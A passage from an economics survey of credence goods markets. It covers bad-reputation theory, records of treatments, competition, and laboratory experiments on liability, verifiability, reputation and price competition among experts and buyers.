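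The seventh customer can work this out too. Whatever his car needs, a patient honest mechanic would give him a tune-up and a bad one would replace the engine. Either way, the customer's average payoff is −1, so he stays away. Customers therefore leave after six replacements instead of seven. The mechanic then faces the same problem with the sixth customer, who also stays away. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though he has a 99 percent chance of being honest.

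The mechanic could try mixing some needless tune-ups with correct repairs, but Mailath and Samuelson's version of the proof rules this out too. Suppose there is a highest level of suspicion at which any customer would still hire him. Customers come only if he does the right repair often enough, so an engine replacement is always noticeably more likely from a bad mechanic than from a good one. In the example, each replacement raises the odds that he is bad by at least a third. When suspicion is close to the limit, one more replacement would end his career, so a patient mechanic refuses to do it and the customer doesn't come after all.

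Patience makes honest repair harder here, the opposite of its effect in the basic condition. With a discount factor below 0.8, the mechanic would not give a customer the wrong repair to protect his record. He could then do the right repair every time, and customers would come unless they saw seven replacements in a row.

### When reputation is bad

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, identify the features that produce this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and if they do, later customers learn nothing about what the expert would have done. Customers come only if the expert is sufficiently likely to take what they call a friendly action, such as doing the right repair. Every friendly action must also sometimes produce a bad signal, meaning one that is more likely to come from an unfriendly expert, such as an engine replacement.

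The expert must also have a temptation, which is another action that makes every bad signal less likely and every other signal more likely. For example, giving every car a tune-up cuts the chance of an engine replacement from one half to zero. A technical condition must also hold, and it does if staying away is the worst that customers can do to the expert, or if only two signals are possible. Finally, customers must think that the expert may be committed to an unfriendly action, and must not think it too likely that he is committed to a friendly one. In any such market, a very patient expert earns little more than he would if no customers came.

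Ely and colleagues show that the market can still fail when drivers also learn whether earlier repairs succeeded, if that information is even slightly inaccurate. But the more accurate the information is, the more patient the mechanic must be for the market to fail, and the result no longer holds if customers can observe exactly how he responds to each diagnosis. Verification could make reputation work better partly because a reliable check of what each car needed would come close to providing this information. It would clear a mechanic who had replaced seven worn-out engines.

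The mechanic could also build a better reputation by paying early customers enough to make a visit worthwhile whatever repair he did. They would come, and he could eventually show that he was not the bad type.

In another of the paper's examples, a teacher can teach well or badly, and can either collect student evaluations honestly or manipulate them so that they are certain to be good. If students suspect that he may be a bad teacher who manipulates evaluations, good evaluations count slightly against him, because a good teacher who collects them honestly usually, but not always, gets good ones. He could dispel the suspicion by teaching badly and collecting the evaluations honestly, but students who expect him to do this don't take the class.

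There are two main replies to the bad-reputation result. Ely and Välimäki themselves show that the loss is avoidable if customers also care about the long run. One-time customers ignore how later customers would benefit from learning more about the mechanic. A taxi company with a large fleet would count that benefit. One more doubtful visit might cost the company 1 on average, but if the mechanic turned out to be honest, the company could gain 1 on each later visit.

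The other reply concerns mechanics who always do the right repair, even if it ruins their record. If customers think this type is likely enough, there is a good equilibrium in which the ordinary honest mechanic also does well. In the example, the first customer would come if more than half of mechanics were of this type, even if the rest gave him −1 on average. However, Ely and colleagues also find that the market can still fail when such mechanics greatly outnumber the bad ones, if both types are rare.

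Drivers do hire mechanics, so the complete collapse of trade is best read as a limiting case. A milder form of the problem seems more plausible, in which an expert whose public record lists costly treatments may avoid recommending one to a customer who needs it.

### Records that show only the treatment

A record of treatments can also help keep experts honest, even if nobody learns what the customers needed. In *Experts and Their Records*, the experts are purely selfish and earn more from major treatments than from minor ones. Customers see which treatments each expert has supplied and choose whom to hire, but they have to hire someone.

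Customers can keep an expert honest by returning less often after a major treatment. Suppose the mark-up is 2 on a minor treatment and 4 on a major one, and the discount factor is 0.9. If customers always return after a minor treatment, an expert who supplied only minor ones would earn 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 in present value. A major treatment earns 2 more immediately, but customers can offset this by returning with probability 8/9, since 4 + 0.9 × 8/9 × 20 is also 20. The expert then has no reason to prefer either treatment and can supply the one the customer needs. With these mark-ups, such an equilibrium exists whenever the discount factor is at least one half. Choosing the expert with the most balanced record would not work, because experts would then pick whichever treatment balanced their record.

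Repeat business can keep an expert honest in the same way as equal mark-ups, because future business makes up the difference in profit between treatments. This also depends on customers knowing the mark-ups. If only the experts know them, they cannot be honest all the time. Very patient experts can still be honest almost all the time under a kind of quota, which makes them later supply whichever treatment they have neglected, whether or not customers need it.

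Honest experts also lose customers whenever they supply a major treatment, as in the bad-reputation model. The market survives because the experts will not sacrifice profit for their customers' sake, and because a driver who leaves one garage must go to another.

### Refusing a repair to test the advice

A customer who refuses a repair soon learns how serious the problem was, which can expose hidden fraud. Fong, Liu and Meng (2018), in *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, study a single expert who meets a new customer in each period. They assume that later customers can see the price, the recommendation, the earlier customer's decision and the result.

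Suppose the expert is a garage with one treatment, a repair that is worth its cost only if the fault is serious. Half of all faults are serious. A serious fault costs the driver 15 if left unrepaired and costs the garage 10 to repair. A minor fault costs the driver 4 if left unrepaired and costs the garage 6 to repair, so it is better not to repair it. If the garage met only one customer, there would be no trade. The garage would repair a serious fault only at a price of at least 10, but at that price it would recommend the repair whether the fault was serious or minor. The driver would then refuse, because the average fault costs only 9.5 if left unrepaired.

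With repeated business, the garage can charge 15 and recommend the repair only for serious faults. Drivers gain nothing at that price, so they are willing to refuse sometimes. If a driver refuses and the fault turns out to be minor, everyone knows that the garage lied, and nobody hires it again. At a discount factor of 0.96, refusing 15 percent of recommendations is just enough to keep the garage honest, but it leaves 15 percent of serious faults unrepaired.

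Drivers can refuse less often if the garage is more patient, but they must still refuse sometimes, because otherwise the garage could lie without risk. Honest trade therefore never becomes fully efficient. If drivers could recognise an unneeded repair afterwards, a discount factor of about 0.78 would be enough for full efficiency in this example.

A less patient garage can earn more by charging everyone 9.5 and repairing every car. It loses 0.5 on each serious fault and earns 3.5 on each minor one. It would like to turn away the serious cases, but customers would notice and stop coming, and that threat deters it if its discount factor is at least 0.25. In the example, this policy is more profitable than honesty up to a discount factor of 0.9. So a moderately patient expert overtreats, while a very patient one is honest but leaves some serious problems untreated. In both cases, the garage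 takes the whole gain from trade.

Both policies assume the garage is liable for fixing any car whose owner accepts the repair. Fong and colleagues note that reputation can replace liability if the expert is patient enough. If a garage took the 15 and did nothing, the driver would bear the full loss and the public record would show it. At a discount factor of 0.96, the garage would save 10 by skipping a serious repair but lose future business worth 51. Liability is therefore most useful where the expert has little future business to lose.

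An expert can also make advice more believable by giving up some of the profit from lying. In *Using Customer Service to Build Clients' Trust*, Fong, Hu and colleagues consider an expert who adds customer service when recommending the serious treatment. The service costs more than it is worth, but clients accept the recommendation more often, and both efficiency and the expert's profit increase.

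### Competition

Competition lets drivers test a garage's advice by asking another garage, which hurts them less than leaving the car unrepaired. Fong and colleagues extend their model to several experts and assume that an expert loses all future business if a second opinion exposes a lie. A driver who gets the same advice twice accepts it, so every serious fault gets repaired. But some lying has to remain, as in Kim's model of costly checks.

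In the last example, suppose a second visit costs the driver 0.3 and garages charge 10.3. The garages then lie to about 5 percent of drivers with minor faults. Drivers pay much less than the 15 a single garage would charge, and the market works better overall even though the garages are less honest.

Honesty is harder to sustain with more competitors, because each garage has fewer future customers to lose. The discount factor has to be at least 0.76 with two garages and 0.94 with ten, and the threshold approaches 1 as the number of garages grows. Lower margins also make honesty harder to sustain in the basic condition. Fong and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Mimra and others (2016) in which price competition undermined reputation.

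Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, shows how competition can also strengthen reputation. He starts with a single firm whose customers see only whether its work succeeded, and even careful work sometimes fails. After a long run of successes, customers become so sure of the firm that they blame any failure on bad luck. The firm can then stop making an effort, so customers can't expect it to keep working hard forever.

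A firm with rivals has to look better than they do. In the equilibrium Hörner studies, some competitors always have a spotless record, so customers leave after a single failure and good firms keep working hard. Prices rise with reputation and include a premium for quality. Rivals do not undercut that premium, because customers would take an unusually low price as a sign that the firm charging it had stopped making an effort.

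This model is about experience goods. For expert services, customers' threat to leave would work in the same way only against undertreatment. The threat also drives out honest firms. If careful work succeeds nine times in ten, fewer than half of the good firms survive seven periods.

Mailath and Samuelson describe a solution that doesn't require rivals. If a firm may pass to an incompetent new owner at any time without customers knowing, they can never be completely sure that the firm is competent. Each result therefore continues to affect what they will pay, and effort remains worthwhile for the firm as long as it is not too expensive.

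## The laboratory experiment that tested both remedies together

Theory predicts that if everyone cares only about money and knows when a market will end, verifiability makes the market fully efficient and reputation alone changes nothing. Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions with 936 students. Verifiability alone was almost useless, and reputation alone did little better. Among markets without liability, those with both remedies and competing experts did best, but they were only about half as efficient as markets with liability.

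### How the experiment worked

The students traded in the standard market for 16 periods, in groups of four experts and four buyers with fixed roles. Dulleck and colleagues varied four features: liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. They tested all 16 combinations, and each student took part in only one. Students earned 14 euros on average. Four points were worth one euro, so an expert who saved 4 points by undertreating a buyer gained one euro.

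Without competition, the computer paired each buyer with a random expert in every period, and the buyer could accept that expert's prices or stay out. With competition, buyers saw the prices of all four experts and chose among them. One expert could then serve several buyers, and an expert without customers received the outside option of 1.6.

In the conditions with reputation, every expert had a fixed identity, and every buyer had a private record of which expert they had dealt with in each earlier period, the prices that expert had posted and the buyer's own profit. Buyers could work out from their profit what they had paid and whether the service had solved their problem. Without competition, a buyer met each expert only about four times in 16 periods, so the buyer's record of any one expert was short.

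The software enforced liability and verifiability, so no expert could break either rule.

### Predictions and results

Without competition, theory predicts that the market will break down if there is no safeguard, and that experts will trade honestly at prices {6, 10} if there is verifiability. Private records should change neither outcome, because everyone knows that the sixteenth period is the last.

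Competition should bring nearly every buyer into the market even without safeguards. An expert who charges 3 and always supplies the cheap service earns 1 per customer, so serving two customers earns more than the outside option. Experts would still undertreat everyone who needed the expensive service, so the market would achieve less than a seventh of the possible gains.

If buyers in such a market can also recognise experts, a better outcome is possible. In an example from Dulleck and colleagues, experts charge 5 for the first nine periods and supply the right service whenever they have at least two customers. If one expert has the most customers in the ninth period and treats them properly, all four buyers go to that expert for the last seven periods. Everyone expects poor service at a price of 3 in those periods, so buyers lose nothing by rewarding the expert who treated them well. The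 reward is worth up to 16.8 to the expert, which is enough to make the earlier honesty profitable even though everyone knows when the game ends.

The table compares the predictions with the results for the eight conditions without liability. The undertreatment figures cover only customers who needed the expensive service, and the overcharging figures cover only those who needed and got the cheap service from an expert whose two prices differed. The last column gives the efficiency of the same market with liability added.

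| Competition | Remedy | Predicted efficiency | Actual efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency with liability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Neither | 0 | 0.18 | 53% | 88% | 0.84 |
| No | Reputation | 0 | 0.27 | 56% | 62% | 0.72 |
| No | Verifiability | 1 | 0.16 | 60% | Impossible | 0.81 |
| No | Both | 1 | 0.30 | 38% | Impossible | 0.71 |
| Yes | Neither | Under 1/7 | 0.13 | 73% | 79% | 0.92 |
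| Yes | Reputation | Under 1/7, or up to almost 1 | 0.14 | 64% | 62% | 0.96 |
| Yes | Verifiability | 1 | 0.34 | 53% | Impossible | 0.88 |
| Yes | Both | 1 | 0.46 | 36% | Impossible | 0.93 |

The prediction for competition without either remedy looks accurate partly by coincidence. Experts almost never posted a high price as low as 3. The average high price in completed trades was 5.73, about a quarter of customers stayed out, and about a quarter of the customers who needed the expensive service got it.

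### Each remedy alone

Without competition, adding verifiability had no significant effect on efficiency, undertreatment or the share of buyers who traded, which was 45 percent without verifiability and 50 percent with it. Both markets did better than a complete breakdown but far worse than full efficiency.

Verifiability stopped overcharging, and the average price paid fell from 7.08 to 6.44. But buyers hardly benefited. They earned 1.06 per period with verifiability and 1.00 without it, both less than the 1.6 they would have collected by staying out of the market. Experts responded to verifiability by charging more for the cheap service, whose average price in completed trades rose from 4.67 to 5.84. With liability alone, 82 percent of buyers traded and they earned 2.12.

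In the market with no safeguards, 27 percent of experts supplied the right service in all 16 periods, and just under 30 percent always supplied the cheap one. With verifiability, 16 percent always supplied the right service and 39 percent always supplied the cheap one. Buyers have trouble learning from such a mixture of experts. In these two markets, buyers traded again in the next period 57 percent of the time after sufficient service and 32 percent of the time after undertreatment.

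In the market with no safeguards, adding reputation raised the share of buyers who traded from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent. Both changes were significant. Undertreatment did not fall, and the rise in efficiency from 0.18 to 0.27 was not significant. Experts' earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21 per period. Buyers' earnings fell from 1.00 to 0.75, but not significantly. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that private records may have made buyers too trusting, since they traded more often although undertreatment did not fall.

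One would expect nearly the reverse, since buyers notice undertreatment but not overcharging. A possible reason is that buyers saw the price they paid. A low bill for a service that worked was good evidence of an honest expert, and some experts may have charged the low price to win the buyer's trust. But the effect may be weaker than it looks. In a regression that also controls for prices, just one term for reputation's effect on overcharging is significant, and it applies only under liability.

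Huck, Lünser and Tyran had earlier found large benefits from reputation in experiments on experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues point out that these experiments correspond to a version of their market in which every buyer needs the expensive service and so always detects cheating. In their standard market, half of the customers need only the cheap service, so a buyer may have to visit a dishonest expert several times before detecting the cheating.

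### Whether the remedies work better together

Two remedies are complements if each does more good when the other is present. The next table shows how the results changed when buyers gained private records, with and without verifiability.

| Effect of adding reputation | Without verifiability | With verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, no competition | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Efficiency, with competition | +0.01 | +0.12 |
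| Undertreatment, no competition | +3 points | −22 points |
| Undertreatment, with competition | −9 points | −17 points |

Reputation helped more with verifiability than without it in all four comparisons. In the same data, verifiability raised efficiency in competitive markets by 0.21 without reputation and by 0.32 with it. Without competition, verifiability made almost no difference, lowering efficiency by 0.02 without reputation and raising it by 0.03 with reputation.

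The evidence for complementarity is weaker than this pattern suggests. Adding reputation produced no statistically significant change in efficiency or undertreatment in any of the four comparisons. Each competitive condition had only six groups of eight students, so the tests could detect only fairly large and consistent differences.

Dulleck and colleagues did not report the most useful tests. They compared markets that differed in competition and reputation, but they compared markets with and without verifiability only where there was neither competition nor reputation. In competitive markets without reputation, efficiency was 0.34 with verifiability and 0.13 without it. In competitive markets with reputation, it was 0.46 with verifiability and 0.14 without it. They did not test either difference, but they published their data with the article, so others can.

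Competition significantly improved markets with verifiability. Efficiency rose from 0.16 to 0.34 with competition, and to 0.46 with competition and reputation. With both, undertreatment also fell significantly, from 60 to 36 percent. Without verifiability, efficiency stayed between 0.13 and 0.27, and no two of the four markets differed significantly. This suggests that verifiability and competition are complements, although a significant effect in one set of markets and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the two effects differ.

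The regression comes closest to a direct test of whether reputation and verifiability are complements. It estimates how each feature affects the chance of undertreatment at given prices, and includes a term for markets with both remedies. The coefficient on this term is −0.63, significant at the 5 percent level. An effect of this size would lower a 50 percent chance of undertreatment to about 26 percent. At prices of {6, 8} without competition, the other reputation terms roughly cancel out, so reputation makes little difference without verifiability but clearly reduces undertreatment with it. The corresponding coefficient for trade is close to zero and not significant, so combining the remedies seems to have improved experts' behavior without making buyers come more often.

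This result also warrants caution. The term is one of twelve interactions in the regression for undertreatment. In a 2009 version of the paper, Dulleck and colleagues left out all terms combining two market features, because a standard model-selection criterion favoured the simpler regression. Another coefficient in the published version implies that reputation reduces undertreatment much less when experts compete. This is hard to reconcile with the raw figures, in which undertreatment was lower with reputation in both pairs of competitive markets. The regression therefore supports complementarity, but not strongly.

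Private records might deter more undertreatment when buyers can verify the service, because the expert then gains less by undertreating. At {6, 8}, an expert who undertreats a buyer and bills for the expensive service earns 6 instead of 2, a gain of 4. If the bill has to match the work, he earns 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2. However, a returning customer is also worth less to an expert who can't overcharge. An expert who always supplies the right service earns 2.4 above the outside option per visit if he can overcharge, and 1.4 if he can't. The threat of losing about 1.7 future visits is therefore enough to deter undertreatment without verifiability, compared with about 1.4 visits with it. The advantage of verifiability is small at these prices, but it grows as the mark-ups get closer together. At equal mark-ups, an expert who can't overcharge gains nothing from undertreatment, so the prospect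 of any future business is enough to deter it.

These figures are consistent with the main finding that verifiability has "at best a minor" effect. That finding rests mainly on the two markets without competition or reputation, where verifiability changed nothing, and on the comparison with liability. Dulleck and colleagues note that competition improved efficiency when services were verifiable. Even an efficiency of 0.46 is low compared with the 0.93 that the same market achieved with liability.

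In the market with both remedies and competition, undertreatment caused most of the remaining loss. An honest trade gains 2.8. Experts undertreated 36 percent of the customers who needed the expensive service, which wasted about 1.1 of this gain per trade, and overtreatment wasted about another 0.4. Experts overtreated 19 percent of the customers who needed the cheap service, significantly more than the 5 percent in the market with verifiability alone. The combination therefore reduced undertreatment, which buyers notice, but increased overtreatment, which they don't.

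Buyers still gained from the combination. They earned 2.59 per period with both remedies and competition, and 2.18 with verifiability and competition. These were the only two markets without liability in which the average buyer earned more than by staying out.

### Why verifiability disappointed

Verifiability should make experts honest only if they post equal mark-ups. When Dulleck and colleagues tested verifiability alone, 29 of the 704 price lists, or about 4 percent, had equal mark-ups. The most common list, {6, 8}, made up 38 percent and gives a selfish expert a reason to undertreat.

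The list {6, 8} seems to appeal because it looks fair. If the expert is honest, each side earns 4 when the buyer needs the cheap service and 2 when the buyer needs the expensive one. *Credence Goods Deception* (2026) calls this an equal-surplus sharing rule. Under the predicted list, {6, 10}, a buyer who needed the expensive service would earn nothing.

Competition made equal mark-ups more common. They accounted for 23 percent of the price lists in the competitive market with verifiability, which may partly explain why verifiability worked better there. But experts probably did not choose these prices to prove their honesty. The two most popular equal mark-up lists, {3, 7} and {4, 8}, were about as common in the competitive market without verifiability, where they could not prove honesty because the expert could charge the high price for either service.

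The shortage of equal mark-ups cannot be the whole explanation, because experts also misbehaved when they posted them. With verifiability alone, they overtreated about 40 percent of the customers who bought at such prices and needed only the cheap service. Standard theory assumes this does not happen. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016) argue in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* that many experts also care how their earnings compare with the buyer's.

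At prices {4, 8}, for example, the expert earns 2 whichever service he supplies. A buyer who needs the cheap service earns 6 if he gets it and 2 if he gets the expensive one. An expert who dislikes earning less than the buyer will therefore overtreat this buyer, because that makes their earnings equal at no cost to the expert. A buyer who needs the expensive service earns 2 if he gets it and loses 4 if he doesn't, so the same expert will treat him properly. A spiteful expert would supply the wrong service in both cases, and one who wants the largest total gain would supply the right one.

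To test this, Kerschbamer and colleagues ran a new experiment with 128 students. They used the earlier market with verifiability but no reputation or competition, except that the computer set the prices. The high price was always 8, and the low price varied at random. One version used five price lists, and the other left out {3, 8}. The table shows how often experts supplied the wrong service in the last ten periods. Where it gives two figures, there is one for each version.

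| Prices | Expert's profit on cheap and expensive service | Undertreatment | Overtreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 8} | 1 and 2 | 5% | 91% |
| {4, 8} | 2 and 2 | 10% and 24% | 33% and 53% |
| {5, 8} | 3 and 2 | 74% and 78% | 0% and 10% |
| {6, 8} | 4 and 2 | 88% and 76% | 8% and 0% |
| {7, 8} | 5 and 2 | 82% and 64% | 0% and 0% |

Experts responded strongly to the mark-ups, as the theory predicts, but equal mark-ups did not make them reliably honest. Equal mark-ups still worked much better than the fair-looking prices. An honest trade gains 2.8. Based on these rates, wrong services wasted between 1.0 and 1.8 of that gain at the equal mark-up prices {4, 8}, and between 2.3 and the full 2.8 at the fair-looking prices {6, 8}.

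Kerschbamer and colleagues could classify 53 of the 64 experts by their choices. At prices {4, 8}, 26 of these 53 supplied the right service. Half of the 26 also did so at other prices, where it cost them money. The other half did so only when it cost them nothing, as standard theory assumes everyone does. Another 13 experts disliked unequal earnings and supplied the expensive service to everyone at {4, 8}. Three were spiteful, two preferred unequal earnings, and nine cared only about their own profit.

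Confusion is unlikely to explain these differences. In the last 12 periods, 88 percent of the experts responded consistently to changes in the low price. Experts who gave up money to help buyers or to make earnings more equal earned significantly less per trade than the rest, so acting on their preferences cost them money. However, the experiment does not directly show why experts choose prices like {6, 8} when they can set their own.

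The mixture of motives can explain why verifiability did worse than predicted and the market without safeguards did better. Without safeguards, theory predicts that experts will treat every buyer as badly as possible, so spite can't make the outcome worse and any concern for buyers improves it. With verifiability and equal mark-ups, theory predicts that every buyer gets the right service, so concern for buyers can't improve the outcome, but spite or dislike of unequal earnings can easily worsen it, because supplying the wrong service costs the expert nothing.

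The effect of liability depends less on experts' motives. Liability rules out undertreatment, and without verifiability the expert can charge the high price for either service. Overtreating instead of overcharging would then cost the expert 4 and leave the buyer no worse off, so even a spiteful expert has no reason to do it.

Experts may also have overtreated more in competitive markets because they cared how their earnings compared with buyers' earnings. At {3, 7}, an honest expert earns 1 from a buyer who needs the cheap service, while the buyer earns 7. Supplying the expensive service instead would cut the buyer's earnings to 3 and leave the expert's unchanged. But some of the increase probably occurred simply because more price lists made the expensive service more profitable. With verifiability and competition, about 13 percent did so, compared with about 2 percent when there was no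 competition.

Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that customers and employers should look for experts with the right attitudes as well as the right training. They suggest, for instance, that a record of volunteer work could help identify suitable applicants for health care jobs. An expert who is willing to give up some profit to benefit the customer will supply the right service even if the mark-ups are slightly unequal, so the price setter doesn't need to know the expert's costs exactly.

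### Private records, perfect diagnosis and a known end

The experiment tested a weak form of reputation. A buyer who was undertreated could not warn the other three, so an expert who cheated one buyer risked losing only that buyer's future visits. Dulleck and colleagues left open whether public records would have a stronger effect, and other experiments have since examined that question. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which puts AI agents in the same market, also keeps the records private.

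Participants knew the experiment would end after the sixteenth period, which also weakened the effect of reputation. Any selfish expert could safely cheat in that last period, and without competition, a buyer and an expert who had just met could expect only a few more meetings. The small effect of reputation in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about its effect on long-lived businesses.

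Diagnosis in the experiment was free and always correct, and the right service always worked, so a buyer with an unsolved problem knew that the expert had undertreated him. Real diagnoses can be wrong, so private records would probably deter less undertreatment outside the laboratory. Dulleck and colleagues note that a doctor who is liable for failed treatments but cannot be sure of the diagnosis has a reason to choose the more extensive treatment. They add that insurance and externally set prices can also encourage overtreatment in medicine, which may be why overtreatment was much rarer in the laboratory than it seems to be in health care.

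Both safeguards were free and could not fail. No expert could evade liability by blaming the driver, and no buyer had to pay a lawyer or prove that a bill was false. The results therefore make both safeguards look better than they would be in practice. The efficiency measure also favors liability, which removed undertreatment, a waste in itself. Verifiability removed overcharging, which is not wasteful in itself, so it could raise efficiency only by changing which service experts chose or by bringing more buyers into the market. The gap between 0.16 and 0.84 is the gain from a perfect ban on undertreatment in this market, and a court or warranty that catches only some failed repairs would achieve less.

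## Laboratory experiments on ratings, price competition and disclosure

Dulleck and colleagues tested only private records. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013; journal version 2016) added public records to the same market and also varied whether experts could set their own prices. They found that prices mattered much more than records.

### Public records with fixed and competitive prices

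The main experiment had 256 participants. The groups, payoffs and number of periods were the same as in the earlier experiment, with neither liability nor verifiability, and buyers chose among the four experts. With private records, buyers again saw only the details of their own past visits. With public records, they saw the same details of all four buyers' visits, including what each expert had charged and whether the service had solved the problem.

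Experts set their own prices in half of the groups. In the other half, the computer fixed prices at {4, 8} for the first nine periods and at {0, 3} for the last seven. The drop mimics an equilibrium in which experts treat buyers properly until the ninth period and then exploit their reputations. Mimra and colleagues therefore limit their comparisons to the first nine periods.

| Prices | Records | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
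|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Private | 31% | 71% | 0.70 |
| Fixed | Public | 24% | 41% | 0.84 |
| Competitive | Private | 58% | 78% | 0.59 |
| Competitive | Public | 63% | 87% | 0.63 |

The efficiency figures are not comparable with those of Dulleck and colleagues, because zero here means the worst possible result rather than no trade.

Price competition raised undertreatment by about 33 percentage points, and the increase was significant whether records were public or private. It also raised overcharging significantly overall, but only because of the groups with public records. When records were private, experts overcharged about equally often with or without price competition.

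The effect of public records is much less certain. They did not significantly change undertreatment with either fixed or competitive prices. With fixed prices, overcharging fell from 71 to 41 percent, but the p-value was 0.066 because experts in three of the eight markets with public records still overcharged often. With competitive prices, overcharging rose from 78 to 87 percent. Mimra and colleagues call this rise significant, but its p-value of 0.093 is only weakly significant by their own convention, and only one of their two regression methods confirms it. The clearest benefit of public records was that, with fixed prices, they raised the share of buyers who traded from 73 to 96 percent.

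In the first nine periods of the earlier experiment, experts who competed on price undertreated 61 percent of the buyers who needed the expensive service when buyers had no records, and 59 percent when buyers had private records. Together with the new figures of 58 and 63 percent, these rates suggest that how much buyers knew about an expert's past made almost no difference under price competition.

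This is surprising, because buyers can detect a bad expert much faster with public records than from their own visits alone. An expert who always supplies the cheap service satisfies half of his customers, so a single buyer needs two visits on average to detect him. If he serves all four buyers in one period, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one is left with an unsolved problem that everyone can see. Slow detection therefore cannot explain why reputation failed in these markets.

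### How price cuts weakened reputation

Mimra and colleagues' explanation is that experts with bad records cut their prices and buyers came back. Experts posted an average price of 7.30 for the expensive service before they first undertreated someone and 6.04 afterwards. Prices were falling over time anyway, so a bad record probably accounts for only part of that drop. But under price competition, buyers returned significantly more often to experts who had undertreated them than they did under fixed prices.

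Lower prices also reduced the profit from keeping a customer. Buyers in the competitive markets paid 5.38 on average with private records and 5.15 with public ones. The right service costs an expert 4 on average, so an expert who always supplied it would earn 1.38 or 1.15 per customer. Undertreating a customer saves 4, about the profit from three future visits. At the fixed prices {4, 8}, an expert who supplies the right service but always charges 8 earns 4 per customer, so losing one future visit cancels the gain from undertreating. Fixed prices thus gave experts a reason to treat buyers properly partly because experts could keep overcharging them.

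The price posted for the expensive service fell significantly more between the first and tenth periods when records were public. Mimra and colleagues conclude that price competition was stronger because buyers could see what everyone else had paid, and that this made proper treatment less profitable.

They also tested whether the result depended on the fixed prices by having another 64 participants trade at {3, 7} for the first nine periods. Experts undertreated 28 percent of the buyers who needed the expensive service with private records and 33 percent with public ones, still far less than under price competition. The overcharging rate was 68 percent with private records and 70 percent with public ones, so the apparent benefit of public records disappeared. An expert who bills honestly earns 2 per customer at {4, 8} but only 1 at {3, 7}, which may be too little to make honest billing worthwhile.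 This conclusion is tentative because there were only four groups for each kind of record.

Both fixed price lists set prices well above what buyers paid in the competitive markets, and fixed prices may have helped mainly because they were high. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a regulator could reduce fraud by fixing prices at the competitive level. Mimra and colleagues avoided such low prices because a price below the cost of the expensive service might cause undertreatment.

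Fixed prices improved treatment but did not necessarily leave buyers better off. If experts charged 8 whenever they supplied the expensive service and never overtreated, the reported rates imply that buyers kept about 1 per trade with fixed prices and private records, and about 2 with fixed prices and public records. Under price competition, they kept about 1.7 with either kind of record. With private records, the higher bills under fixed prices probably outweighed the value of the better treatment.

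A firm can recover from a bad record by cutting its price or by reforming. *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2026) models firms that can repair a damaged reputation and tests the model in the laboratory. In the model, the option to reform always weakens a firm's incentive to commit to good conduct. These firms are not experts in the sense used here, but the logic is similar, because a garage that can easily win back its customers has less to lose by cheating them.

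### The bad-reputation prediction

Mimra and colleagues describe their results under price competition as first evidence for bad reputation, the theory in which an honest mechanic's efforts to look good drive his customers away. This claim seems too strong. The rise in undertreatment from 58 to 63 percent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). As they acknowledge, the mechanism is also different, because their experts were competing on price rather than trying to prove they were honest.

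Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, tested the theory more directly. The expert knew which of two projects would pay the customer more, but the customer did not. A good expert earned the most when the customer did, while a bad expert's interests conflicted with the customer's. Customers met each expert once, in random order, and decided whether to deal with him. In some sessions they could first see the expert's past choices. Given the payoffs, theory predicted that an observable record would help the expert in some cases and harm him in others.

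Grosskopf and Sarin found that reputation was seldom harmful but helped less than the theory suggests. Mimra and colleagues summarise this result more favourably, reporting that reputation raised experts' earnings even where theory predicted a loss.

The reason seems to be that experts cared about their customers. When this concern conflicted with keeping a good record, they usually put the customer first. If most people are unwilling to protect their record by giving a customer the wrong repair, customers have no reason to expect it and the market does not collapse. The experiment casts doubt on the theory's account of how honest experts behave. But doctors and mechanics who face lawsuits or lasting damage to their careers may feel more pressure to protect their records than laboratory participants do.

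### When buyers always notice cheating

Reputation has worked better in experiments on experience goods, where the buyer always learns the quality after the purchase. In *Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012), the buyer can either play safe or trust a seller, who then chooses between high and low quality. When sellers were anonymous, buyers rarely trusted them, and sellers rarely chose high quality. When buyers could identify sellers, efficiency quadrupled, though only to a third of the maximum. When buyers could also choose between sellers, the trust problem almost disappeared.

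Private records had helped much less in the standard market, perhaps partly because buyers there learn more slowly. Suppose half of all sellers always provide good service and the other half always provide the cheap one. A buyer of an experience good can tell which kind a seller is after one purchase. In the standard market, a buyer whose problem is solved can be only two-thirds sure that the seller is a good one after the first visit, and 80 percent sure after a second success.

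The experiments differ in price-setting as well as detection. Competition almost eliminated the trust problem when sellers did not set prices. A follow-up study by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, found that price competition lowers efficiency because buyers give too little weight to sellers' reputations for quality. Mimra and colleagues put this loss at about half the one they found for expert services. Price competition therefore weakens reputation even where buyers notice all cheating, though apparently less than it does in expert services.

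Gratitude may also explain some of the good behaviour. A seller in the experience-goods market earned a substantial amount whenever a buyer trusted him, and may have wanted to return the favour. Mimra and colleagues point to a version in which sellers received that basic payment whether or not anyone chose them. In that version, sellers with many customers supplied low quality more often than sellers with few, the reverse of the usual pattern. If sellers behaved well mainly because they feared losing customers, those with the most customers should have supplied low quality least often.

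Access to every seller's complete history added nothing in the 2012 experiment. Mimra and colleagues found a similar result in competitive markets, but the likely reasons differ. Buyers of an experience good already learn everything from their own purchases, while buyers of expert services had useful extra information but gave more weight to low prices.

### Ratings without bad marks

The computer kept complete and accurate records in these experiments. Ratings outside the laboratory depend on what customers choose to report, and customers who fear retaliation may not report a bad experience. Keser and Späth (2020), in *The Value of Bad Ratings*, studied what happens when bad ratings are missing altogether.

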